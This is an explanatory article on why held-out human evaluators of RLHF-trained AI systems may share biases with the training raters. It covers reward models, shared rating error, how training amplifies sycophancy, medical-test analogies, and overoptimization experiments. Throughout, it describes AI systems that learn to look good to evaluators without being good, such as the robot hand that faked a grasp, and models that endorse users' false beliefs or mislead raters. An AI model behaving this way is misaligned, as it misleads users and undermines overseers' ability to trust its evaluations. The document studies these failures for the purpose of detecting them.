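# Correlated errors between training raters and held-out human evaluators

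## What a held-out human evaluation can and cannot check

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments. People called training raters read several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those. Other people, called held-out evaluators, take no part in the training and judge the finished model. Developers and readers of public rankings often treat these evaluators' verdict as independent evidence that a model has improved.

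A held-out human evaluation is weaker evidence that a model has improved if the evaluators make the same mistakes as the training raters. Suppose the training raters tended to score confident answers higher, right or wrong, and the model became more confident as a result. New evaluators with the same tendency will also score the model higher, whether or not its answers are any better. A shared preference for long answers, or for answers that agree with the person asking, would have the same effect.

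### From ratings to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, an early model that follows written instructions. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

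In the next stage the model writes a great many answers and needs a score for each, which is more than people can supply. A second model, the reward model, does the scoring in their place. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its training rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

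Here r is the score. If two answers have equal scores, people should choose each of them half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, and uses no other information. So if people regularly chose a wrong answer over a right one, a reward model that gives the wrong answer a higher score has fitted its data correctly.

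Finally, the developers train the AI system to score high. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximize is

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the system now assigns to the answer and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it assigned before this stage began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its weight. A smaller β means more optimization pressure, that is, a stronger push towards answers that score high. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a system that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's flaws. Developers can also repeat the cycle, collecting comparisons of the newer model's answers and fitting a new reward model to them.

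Not every system uses a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, also covers methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which train the AI system directly on people's comparisons. These methods pick up a bias in people's choices just as easily. More importantly, human preference is now one training signal among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and conformity to the company's written behavior guidelines, alongside whether users like the answer, as signals used in updating ChatGPT. Where training includes a real check of correctness, a bias in the ratings has less influence.

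### True quality, human reports and the reward model's score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three measures by which a model could be called "better".

- **True quality** is what the developers want the answer to have, such as correctness, whether or not a rater can see it. Experts working without a time limit can often establish it, but at a cost that rules them out for large-scale use.
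- **Human reports** are what evaluators say about the answer in practice, usually as individuals and usually in a few minutes.
- **The reward model's score** is a cheap automatic stand-in for human reports.

When a tenant asks whether a lease allows subletting, the true quality of the answer depends on what the lease permits. An evaluator with three minutes judges whether the answer seems right, perhaps after glancing at the clause it cites. The reward model's score reflects how people rated similar-looking answers in the past. On easy questions, all three will mostly agree.

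A reward model's score can differ from true quality because the model predicts human reports badly or because human reports are a bad guide to true quality. A held-out evaluation compares the score with fresh human reports, so it directly checks for the first problem. Measuring the second requires an anchor, which is a measure of quality from outside the group of raters, such as an answer key.

True quality is not always well defined. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. The developers have to decide what they want before anyone can call a rating mistaken. For some purposes, such as choosing the more amusing of two limericks, what people like is close to what the developers want. The argument about shared bias matters little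 in those cases, and matters most where an answer can please people and still be wrong.

### Why developers hold people out

The practice comes from the general rule in machine learning that a system should be tested on data that wasn't used to build it. A model that has only fitted the peculiarities of its training data will do worse on new data, so a drop in performance reveals overfitting.

The InstructGPT team held out both prompts and labelers. They took their test prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. They hired separate labelers who produced no training data, to test whether people other than the training labelers also preferred the model's outputs. They also divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested how well those models predicted the fifth group's choices. The criteria also changed a little,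 with labelers prioritizing helpfulness to the user during training and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

Testing with new people and new prompts tends to expose quirks of the original raters and data. A small team might share a house style, one prolific rater might dislike bullet points, or a reward model might have picked up an accidental pattern in a few thousand comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues concluded only what such a test supports, that their models were not simply overfitting to the training labelers. But the separate labelers came from the same vendors as the training labelers, so both groups came from one rater pool, the population from which a developer draws its raters. The new labelers probably shared whatever traits were typical of that pool.

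### Individual, reward-model and shared error

Whether a held-out evaluation will catch a mistake depends on who makes it.

*Individual error* is specific to one rater. For example, someone near the end of a long shift might skim two answers and choose the worse one, when a colleague would have chosen correctly. These errors make an evaluation noisy, but they have no consistent direction, so averaging ratings from more raters reduces the noise.

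*Reward-model error* occurs when the reward model's score differs from people's judgment. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) contains a clear example. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing some much more heavily than others for a high score from an early reward model. Labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries and heavy optimization made them worse, although the reward model predicted that people would like the heavily optimized ones. The reward model had been trained on a limited number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries, and heavy optimization produced summaries outside that range. People could see the decline without special knowledge, and fresh evaluators would have noticed it too. Held-out evaluation catches this kind of failure best. Wen and colleagues add that it is also the less harmful kind, since people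 who recognize a bad output can reject it.

*Shared error* is the part of the mistake that raters have in common. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how people compared video clips to train a robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips could not tell how far away the hand was. A second panel watching the same clips would have been no better able to tell, however large the panel. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth visible, without changing the number of evaluators.

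*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) generalizes the robot's trick. When raters see only part of what happened, training favors behavior that looks good to them, which may not be behavior that is good. Hidden facts are only one source of shared error. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) also mentions common misconceptions and the task itself, since raters whose job is to pick text that breaks no rules may all drift towards evasive answers. Length may be another source. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says a usual fault of preference data is that longer answers look more helpful.

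Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose as a hypothesis to test that sustained stress or distressing material may shift what raters reward, and that people working under the same conditions may shift together. Whether or not this is true, averaging more ratings reduces random errors but does not remove a consistent bias.

Which errors count as reward-model error and which as shared error depends on who the evaluators are. Suppose legal jargon easily impresses crowd workers but not lawyers. A reward model trained on the crowd workers' choices will favor jargon. Held-out crowd workers will approve of the result, but a panel of lawyers will object. So "held out" is an incomplete description of an evaluation without specifying who the evaluators were and what they could see.

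Developers usually test a reward model by training an AI system on it and having people judge what the system writes. Casper and colleagues wrote that because human approval is the signal in both steps, "training and evaluation failures will be correlated."

However, Wen and colleagues point out that during training the AI system receives the reward model's score but never the held-out evaluators' ratings. It can therefore fool those evaluators only with a trick that works on the reward model and also carries over to people. Many tricks will not carry over, and those that do are likely to exploit a weakness that the reward model picked up from people, such as a susceptibility to rhetorical argument. Wen and colleagues went on to test how often this happens in ordinary training, using human evaluators and known answers.

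### Who the held-out evaluators are

In practice several quite different groups do this work.

Crowd workers are the most traditional choice for held-out evaluators. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company uses data work platforms to engage people for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Training raters do preference selection, while evaluators do safety evaluation. Even if no individual does both, workers recruited through the same channels are likely to share habits and working conditions.

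Leaderboard voters are members of the public. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The visitor learns the models' names only after voting. Hiding the names stops people from voting on reputation, but length, tone and confidence can still influence their votes. The votes can also be used for training. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on Arena preferences.

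Company testers are few, but they know what the developer intended. Before each launch, OpenAI has experienced model designers spend time with the new model to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss, a practice it calls "vibe checks". These testers can follow up on a suspicion with more questions, which a worker comparing a single pair of answers usually cannot do.

Ordinary users are the largest group. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small share of them and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users know better than any contractor what they were asking for, but they may click long before they find out whether the advice was good. Their clicks can also serve as training data, and OpenAI added them as a reward signal in an April 2025 update. When clicks are used this way, a trial with other users of the same product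 draws its evaluators from the same pool as the training raters.

### A strong and a weak form of the argument

The worry about shared bias comes in two versions, and evidence against one may leave the other standing.

The strong form of the claim is that once a model has learned to exploit a bias shared by training raters and held-out evaluators, developers cannot use held-out evaluation to determine whether true quality has improved. Approval would rise in the same way whether the answers were getting better, staying the same or getting worse.

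*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a mathematical argument similar to this one. In it, two possible worlds differ in what counts as a good answer, but only on a subset of cases where the feedback is misleading. With a limited number of ratings, nobody can reliably work out which world they are in. The result is narrow because it depends entirely on that subset, and the same analysis shows that someone who could recognize the misleading cases and direct questions to them could tell the worlds apart.

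For the strong form to hold for a whole evaluation, the evaluators' blind spot would have to cover nearly everything that training changed. That is plausible for the robot hand, where viewers could not see the one thing they had to judge. It is much less plausible for a general chatbot, where evaluators can see some differences in quality without an answer key, such as one recipe leaving out the flour. Ghafouri and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of preference data, accept that averaging recovers a real signal when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many tasks with clear differences in quality plausibly meet those conditions.

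The weak form of the claim is that held-out evaluation overstates improvement by an unknown amount. If evaluators accepted 60 out of 100 answers before training and 75 afterwards, the number of correct answers might have risen from 50 to 65, risen from 50 to 55, or stayed at 50. The evaluators would report a gain of 15 in each case, so we couldn't tell from their report how much of the gain is real.

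The claim is only that a held-out human evaluation tends to overstate progress, because training reinforces whatever leads raters to score an answer too high and removes whatever leads them to score it too low. Evaluators can also miss a real improvement, such as a subtle correction in a long proof, in which case their approval understates the progress.

Under the weak form, evaluations can still be useful. If two models exploit a shared bias to the same extent, evaluators may rank them correctly even though both scores are inflated. The ranking becomes unreliable when one model exploits the bias more than the other, which can easily happen if its developer trained it harder on ratings from the same pool.

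Researchers can test both forms with an anchor such as an answer key. They can compare the rise in approval with the rise in correct answers. They can also measure, before and after training, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct. If approval rises with no relation to correctness, the strong form holds for that task. If both rise but approval rises more, the weak form holds there. If both rise by the same amount and the false positive rate does not change, the held-out evaluators were reliable on that task, even if they shared biases with the training raters.

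## Why more raters do not remove a shared error

A developer who distrusts a small panel of evaluators can hire a larger one. How much that helps depends on how much of their error the evaluators have in common. Write the score that rater i gives an answer as

score of rater i = q + s + eᵢ

where q is the answer's true quality, s is the shared error and eᵢ is rater i's individual error. Both errors vary from one answer to the next. If a rater pool likes confident answers, s is high for a confident answer and low for a hesitant one. For now, suppose that the errors average zero over all the answers a model might write, and that individual errors are independent of one another and of s.

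### The effective number of raters

Suppose each rater's total error, s + eᵢ, has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. Two raters have only s in common, so s must account for a share r of the variance and the individual error for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging over n raters divides the individual part by n and leaves the shared part alone:

variance of the average error = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

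With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of raters is how many independent raters would give an average as precise as the actual group's:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

At r = 0.2, 25 raters count as 25/5.8, or 4.3, independent raters. A hundred count as 4.8, so the 75 extra people add only about half an independent rater. The total can never exceed 1/r, which is 5. The first few raters are still worth having, since five count as 2.8.

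Researchers have measured the effective number for panels of AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an effective number of 3.51 for ten judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and an effective number of 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

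According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), even when ten language-model judges all agree, they supply only 3.51 judges' worth of evidence, and changing their model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Ignoring these errors makes results look firmer than they are. When the researchers treated every vote as independent, 79% of their simulated panels gave a statistically significant result, compared with 52% when they counted each pair of answers as one observation. The same arithmetic applies to human panels, but these correlations don't carry over, because people may share more or fewer errors than language models do.

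### Selection by one group, judgment by another

The effective number of raters describes how precisely a group rates unselected answers. Training favors the kind of answer that the training raters scored high, so errors that average zero over all answers do not average zero over the answers that training favors.

Let T be the score an answer gets from the training signal and E the score it gets from held-out evaluators:

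T = q + a
E = q + b

Quality q and the two errors, a and b, are each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors are independent of quality and have correlation ρ with each other. Now take an answer with a training score of 3. The covariance of q with T is 1 and the variance of T is 2, so

expected q = 3 × Cov(q, T) / Var(T) = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

The other 1.5 points are the expected error in the training score. The evaluators' error follows the training raters' error in proportion to the correlation, so its expected value is 1.5ρ, and

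expected report of the evaluators = 1.5 + 1.5ρ

Evaluators with independent errors report 1.5 on average, which is the true value, so the drop from the training score of 3 reveals all of that score's expected error. Evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.6 with those of the training raters report 2.4 on average. This smaller drop reveals 0.6 points of error and leaves 0.9 hidden, and a developer might well mistake it for mild overfitting. A thousand evaluators with the same correlation would also report 2.4 on average, with less scatter.

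The part of the overestimate that held-out evaluators miss grows as selection for high training scores gets stronger. An answer with a training score of 5 has an expected quality of 2.5, but the held-out evaluators would give it a 4, which is still 1.5 points too high.

### When a loss looks like a gain

In this model, expected quality still rises with the training score, so the evaluators exaggerate a real gain. They can also report a gain when quality has fallen, if the feature they overvalue tends to come with worse answers.

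In an example with invented numbers, training raises the share of agreeable answers from 30% to 80%, which lowers average quality by 0.10. Three groups of evaluators judge quality correctly on average, except that they may score agreeable answers too high.

| Points added to an agreeable answer | Effect of 50 points more agreeable answers | Change in true quality | Change the evaluators report |
|---|---|---|---|
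| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| 0.2 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Quality fell by 0.10 when half the answers changed, so each agreeable answer is on average 0.2 worse than the one it replaced. Evaluators who add more than 0.2 to an agreeable answer's score therefore prefer the worse answer.

A bigger panel makes the mistaken result look more certain. Suppose the scores within each model have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 independent scores per model, the standard error of the difference is 0.14, so a reported gain of 0.15 could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 scores per model, the standard error is 0.014, and the evaluators who add 0.5 would almost certainly report an improvement even though the true change is a decline.

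A shared error distorts a comparison between answers only if it varies with the answer. If a generous pool of raters adds one point to every score, the point cancels when evaluators compare two models. Afrin and Shihab (2026) state in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an offset that is constant for a given prompt changes the absolute scores but not which answer wins. For example, raters' fondness for questions about dogs does no harm to the comparison as long as both models answer the same questions and the same people score both. The offset does matter for absolute figures, such as the share of answers that evaluators call acceptable, and for comparing scores from two different pools.

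### What the scores alone cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab show why developers cannot find shared error by examining disagreement between raters, the usual place to look. Their work concerns AI judges and reward models, but the algebra holds for any group whose members score the same answers on a common scale.

Measure disagreement as the average squared distance between each rater's score and the group's mean score. Subtracting the mean removes q, and it removes s as well, since every rater's score contains both. Only individual error is left:

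expected disagreement = (1 − r)σ² × (n − 1)/n

High agreement among raters, which developers often report as a sign of good data, is compatible with any amount of shared error. Five raters who all overrate flattery by the same amount will agree perfectly and all be wrong. If their errors were instead large but unrelated, they would disagree often, but their average might be quite good.

No statistic calculated from the ratings alone can separate true quality from a shared error. Suppose every rater gives answer A an 8 and answer B a 6. A may be two points better, or the two may be equally good, with a confident tone earning A an extra point and a hesitant one losing B a point. The scores are identical in both cases, so anything a developer calculates from them is too. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that the ratings stay the same when any quantity that varies between answers and averages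 zero is added to true quality and subtracted from the shared error. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs an anchor or a further assumption about how the errors arise.

An anchor usually has errors of its own. To estimate the raters' errors, the developer subtracts the anchor's value from each rater's score, so any noise in the anchor enters every rater's estimated error and looks like shared error. If the noise has variance τ², the estimated variance of the shared error is too large by τ².

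Two anchors solve this if their errors are independent. For each answer, subtract the first anchor from rater i's score and the second anchor from rater j's, then remove any constant offsets. This leaves

rater i's error − first anchor's error
rater j's error − second anchor's error

Multiplying the two and averaging over many answers gives the covariance between the errors of rater i and rater j, provided that the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the raters' errors. Under that condition, every product that involves an anchor's error averages to zero. Repeating the calculation for every pair of raters recovers the whole error structure, including the shared part.

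In simulations, one noisy anchor inflated the estimated variance by about τ², as predicted, while the two-anchor estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625. Suitable anchors are harder to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two AI judges from different model families as possible anchors. The judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on grade-school math problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they are unlikely to have both been measuring quality. The method is more credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an answer key and a separate judge.

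Using two anchors to certify a limit on the judges' error also takes a lot of data. The researchers tried it on the math problems with 80 pairs of answers. The allowance for estimation error was about 0.61, while the typical variance they were trying to measure was 0.017. They estimated that they would need around 100,000 pairs.

### Picking the best of many answers

The simplest way to put optimization pressure on a score is to generate K answers and keep the one that scores highest. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how far the winner's score can exceed its true quality. If v is the variance of the group's average error, and constant offsets are set aside,

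expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. The winner's overstatement is its own error, which can't be larger than the largest error among the K answers. When large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the largest of K errors grows slowly with K. For K = 4 the limit is 1.7 standard deviations of the average error, for K = 16 it is 2.4, and for K = 256 it is 3.3. The winner may also be worse than the best of the K answers, and the limit on that expected loss is twice as large.

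Adding raters reduces v, but not below the shared error's contribution. With 25 raters and K = 16, the limit is 0.47σ if the raters' errors are independent and 1.13σ if r = 0.2. At r = 0.2, even an unlimited number of raters would lower the limit only to 1.05σ.

These are upper limits, and typical results are well below them. Across 120 simulated combinations of panel size, correlation and K, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12%. Averaging also helped with real AI judges, although ensembles of reward models share many errors. On the math problems, five judges together chose slightly better answers than single judges did and overstated their quality less. The limits assume that the errors keep behaving the same way as the search goes on. Afrin and Shihab warn that this assumption can fail in full training, where the model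 keeps changing in response to its scores.

### How training amplifies a bias

Raters' shared preference for agreeable answers matters only if training makes the model more agreeable. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief that the user has signaled.

In the training objective described earlier, a penalty with weight β holds the model near its starting point. Write κ = 1/β, so that a larger κ means more optimization pressure. The model that maximizes this objective exactly gives each answer a probability proportional to

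π₀(y|x) × e^(κ r(x, y))

It is the starting model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward answers. Now let g be any feature of an answer, such as 1 if it endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. After training, the average of g is E₀[g e^(κr)] / E₀[e^(κr)], where the subscript 0 means an average over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the average before training gives the formula:

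change in the average of g = Cov₀(g, e^(κr)) / E₀[e^(κr)]

Because the denominator is always positive, training increases a behavior exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with e^(κr) across the starting model's answers.

When the pressure is weak, the change is approximately κ × Cov₀(g, r). For a yes-or-no behavior this becomes

κ × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behavior − average reward without it)

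where p is the share of answers that show the behavior before training. If the starting model almost never endorses a certain false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and weak pressure changes little.

To apply this formula to the invented example of agreeable answers, suppose the training raters also add 0.5 for agreeableness. Since agreeable answers are 0.2 worse, their reward is 0.3 higher overall. If reward differs in no other way, κ = 1 raises the share of agreeable answers from 30% to about 37%, and κ of about 7.4 raises it to 80%. Under strong pressure, however, a few sycophantic answers with exceptionally high rewards can dominate even if sycophantic answers score lower on average.

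The formula holds for any bounded feature, including evaluators' errors. If g is true quality, the formula gives the real gain from training, and if g is the held-out evaluators' error, it gives the amount by which they overstate that gain. They overstate it exactly when their error is associated with high reward across the starting model's answers.

The next question is when raters' choices produce a reward that favors agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that only mixed pairs matter, meaning comparisons between an answer that endorses the false belief and one that corrects it. For each such pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the endorsing answer, and take the average of

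log[P / (1 − P)]

over the pairs that the starting model would produce. If the standard formula for choices fits the raters, the learned reward is higher on average for endorsing answers exactly when this average is positive. If the formula fits badly, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the misfit.

This condition is stricter than a majority preferring agreement, because raters' strong objections in a few cases can offset a mild bias in many. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten endorsing answers. They prefer each of nine endorsing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is outrageous, only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer the endorsing answer in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds of that preference is −0.09, so the learned reward favors correction.

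The bias may arise because raters favor answers that feel supportive, or because they hold the false belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Chatbot Arena voters and ordinary users who click thumbs-up rate answers to their own prompts, whereas contractors often rate answers to other people's.

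The experiments used factual questions with known answers. The researchers added a mistaken suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

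They then measured this tilt on a different model's answers and split the questions by its direction. For each question, they had a model write N answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Raising N made the model more sycophantic on questions where the tilt favored agreement and less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority. Over the full set, a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its starting point. No human evaluators took part, so these results concern the training signal. They support the predicted direction of change, but also show that the same reward models pushed towards the truth on most questions.

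Besides changing the raters, a developer who can detect agreement with false beliefs can penalize it during training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing this agreement. In the invented example, it would be 0.3, the amount by which agreeable answers outscore the others. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, and a model might learn to exploit mistakes in the detector.

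### Medical tests with an imperfect reference

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they estimate a new test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) by comparing it with an older test that also makes mistakes. If both tests miss the same patients, the new test may look better than it is.

It may also look worse. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, showed that correlated errors can leave the estimate too high or too low. Two effects compete. When the reference test is wrong and the new test is right, the new test gets the blame, which lowers its apparent accuracy. Errors that the two tests have in common raise it. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*,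 give the algebra. If the two tests' errors have the same covariance c among sick and healthy people, then

apparent − true sensitivity = [c − (1 − prevalence) × (1 − reference specificity) × (Se + Sp − 1)] / P(reference positive)

where Se and Sp are the new test's true sensitivity and specificity. Take both tests to have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and let c be 0.06, a correlation of about 0.4.

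| Share of people who are sick | True sensitivity | Apparent, independent errors | Apparent, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 76% | 85% |

When few people are sick, correlation brings the estimate closer to the truth. When most are, it pushes the estimate past the truth.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) constructed an example in which a new typhoid test has a true sensitivity of 80%. The test is compared with blood culture, which misses half of all cases but never gives a false positive. The new test's measured sensitivity is 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, and 96% if the errors have a correlation of 0.4 among infected people. Against a different reference that gives false positives, the measured sensitivity is 51% with independent errors and 79% with a correlation of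 0.7.

Evaluators who accept or reject an AI system's answers are an imperfect reference of this kind. Suppose they accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 65%. Approval rises from 50% to 59%, which understates the 15-point gain. Now suppose training also makes wrong answers more persuasive, so that evaluators accept 40% of them. Approval then rises to 66%, a gain of 16 points, because the additional wrong answers they accept offset the understatement. An evaluation can therefore report roughly the correct improvement even when the evaluators have become much easier to fool.

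Dentistry offers a close parallel to training and testing on the same kind of human judgment. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference was a human reading of the same image the system received, and in one other, the reference could not be determined. In one study of cadavers, a single flat digital X-ray revealed 27% of the cases that tissue samples confirmed, while a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. The system and the human reader will both miss a lesion that the X-ray doesn't show.

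One family of commercial products detected 92.3% of cases when two people reading the same X-rays supplied the reference. It detected 47.9% in another study, where specialists reading three-dimensional scans supplied the reference. The studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the gap. Alkhattab and Bokhary note that hiding the AI system's output from the readers would not fix the problem, because they would still see the same image. Holding evaluators out of training has the same limitation.

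The identification limit also applies in medicine, where latent class models estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests from their pattern of agreement, usually by assuming independent errors. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that, for three tests, the estimates "clearly have no basis" when that assumption fails. If two tests share an error that the third does not, the model can rate the third as inaccurate. A summary from the US National Institutes of Health, *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, describes work by Paul Albert and Lori Dodd on models that allow for dependent errors. Different assumptions about the dependence gave different accuracy estimates, and the test results could hardly ever show which assumption was right. Checking even a small percentage of cases against a definitive diagnosis made the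 estimates insensitive to the assumption.

### When correlated evaluators still carry information

The strong form of the argument holds that evaluators with a shared bias cannot show whether quality has improved. The normal model allows a test of this. Knowing only the training score T, a developer is left with a variance of 0.5 in the answer's true quality. Adding the evaluators' score E changes the best estimate of quality to

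(T + E) / (3 + ρ)

and the remaining variance to (1 + ρ)/(3 + ρ). With independent errors the variance falls to 0.33. At a correlation of 0.6 it falls to 0.44, so the evaluators still contribute about a third of what independent ones would. Only at a correlation of 1 do they contribute nothing, because their score then repeats the training score.

To use the evaluators' score well, a developer needs a value for ρ, which can't be determined from the scores. Even a rough correction is better than none. If the training score is 3, the evaluators' score is 2.4 and ρ = 0.6, the correct estimate is 1.5. A developer who wrongly assumed independent errors would estimate 1.8, and one who used the evaluators' score uncorrected would estimate 2.4. Similarly, a simulation study of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly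 assuming independence biased the estimates but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

Developers can sometimes do without ρ if they know which feature biases the scores. If it is agreeableness, they can measure how much the share of agreeable answers rose, and they may be able to estimate the most that evaluators would plausibly add to an answer's score for being agreeable. If the share rose by 50 percentage points and evaluators add at most 0.5, agreeableness can raise the average score by at most 0.25. A reported gain of 0.40 would then include a real improvement of at least 0.15, provided no other bias changed the scores. If the share did not change during training and evaluators value agreeableness equally in every answer, this bias cannot affect the comparison.

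The strong form holds when quality does not affect the evaluators' scores. In the robot hand example, the viewers' scores contained the shared error s and individual error, but no q. The strong form also holds for practical purposes when the evaluators' errors are almost the same as the training raters', or when the biased feature changed enough to account for the whole reported gain.

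## Experiments with simulated raters

Measuring shared error requires a reliable record of true quality and many ratings, both of which are expensive to get from people, so many researchers simulate the raters instead. Models serve as the training raters and the held-out evaluators, and a larger model or an answer key stands in for true quality. The researchers can then compute the error in every score and track how it changes during training.

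Experiments with simulated raters can show how a certain kind of rater fails under optimization pressure, but not how strongly real people's errors correlate, because the researchers chose the models that serve as raters.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

The basic design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI paper that used a reward model in place of human raters. The researchers took a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from the InstructGPT project and called its score the "gold" score. In each pair of answers, they always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model for a proxy's score, either by reinforcement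 learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

best of n: gold score = d(c₁ − c₂d)
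reinforcement learning: gold score = d(c₁ − c₂ log d)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants fitted separately for each method. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = c₁/(2c₂) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict runs with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and milder declines. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers later found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

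This is the easy case for held-out evaluation because the gold model both supplied the ratings and defined true quality, so the simulated raters made no mistakes. All the error came from the reward model, and an evaluator that agreed with the gold model would have detected the decline. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the labelers' own mistakes, such as being fooled by the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

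### Reward models with the same blind spots

Studying shared error requires several raters whose mistakes can overlap. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google created such raters for *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by repeating training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's random choices. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 on general text at each of three sizes, using the seed to set each copy's initial parameters and the sample of text it read. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times on the same data, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article.

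On ordinary test comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. They disagreed much more once the researchers used one of them to pick the best of many answers. These are the average scores for Reddit summaries with the largest reward models:

| Who scores the chosen summary | One summary, no selection | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
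| Reward models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Reward models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

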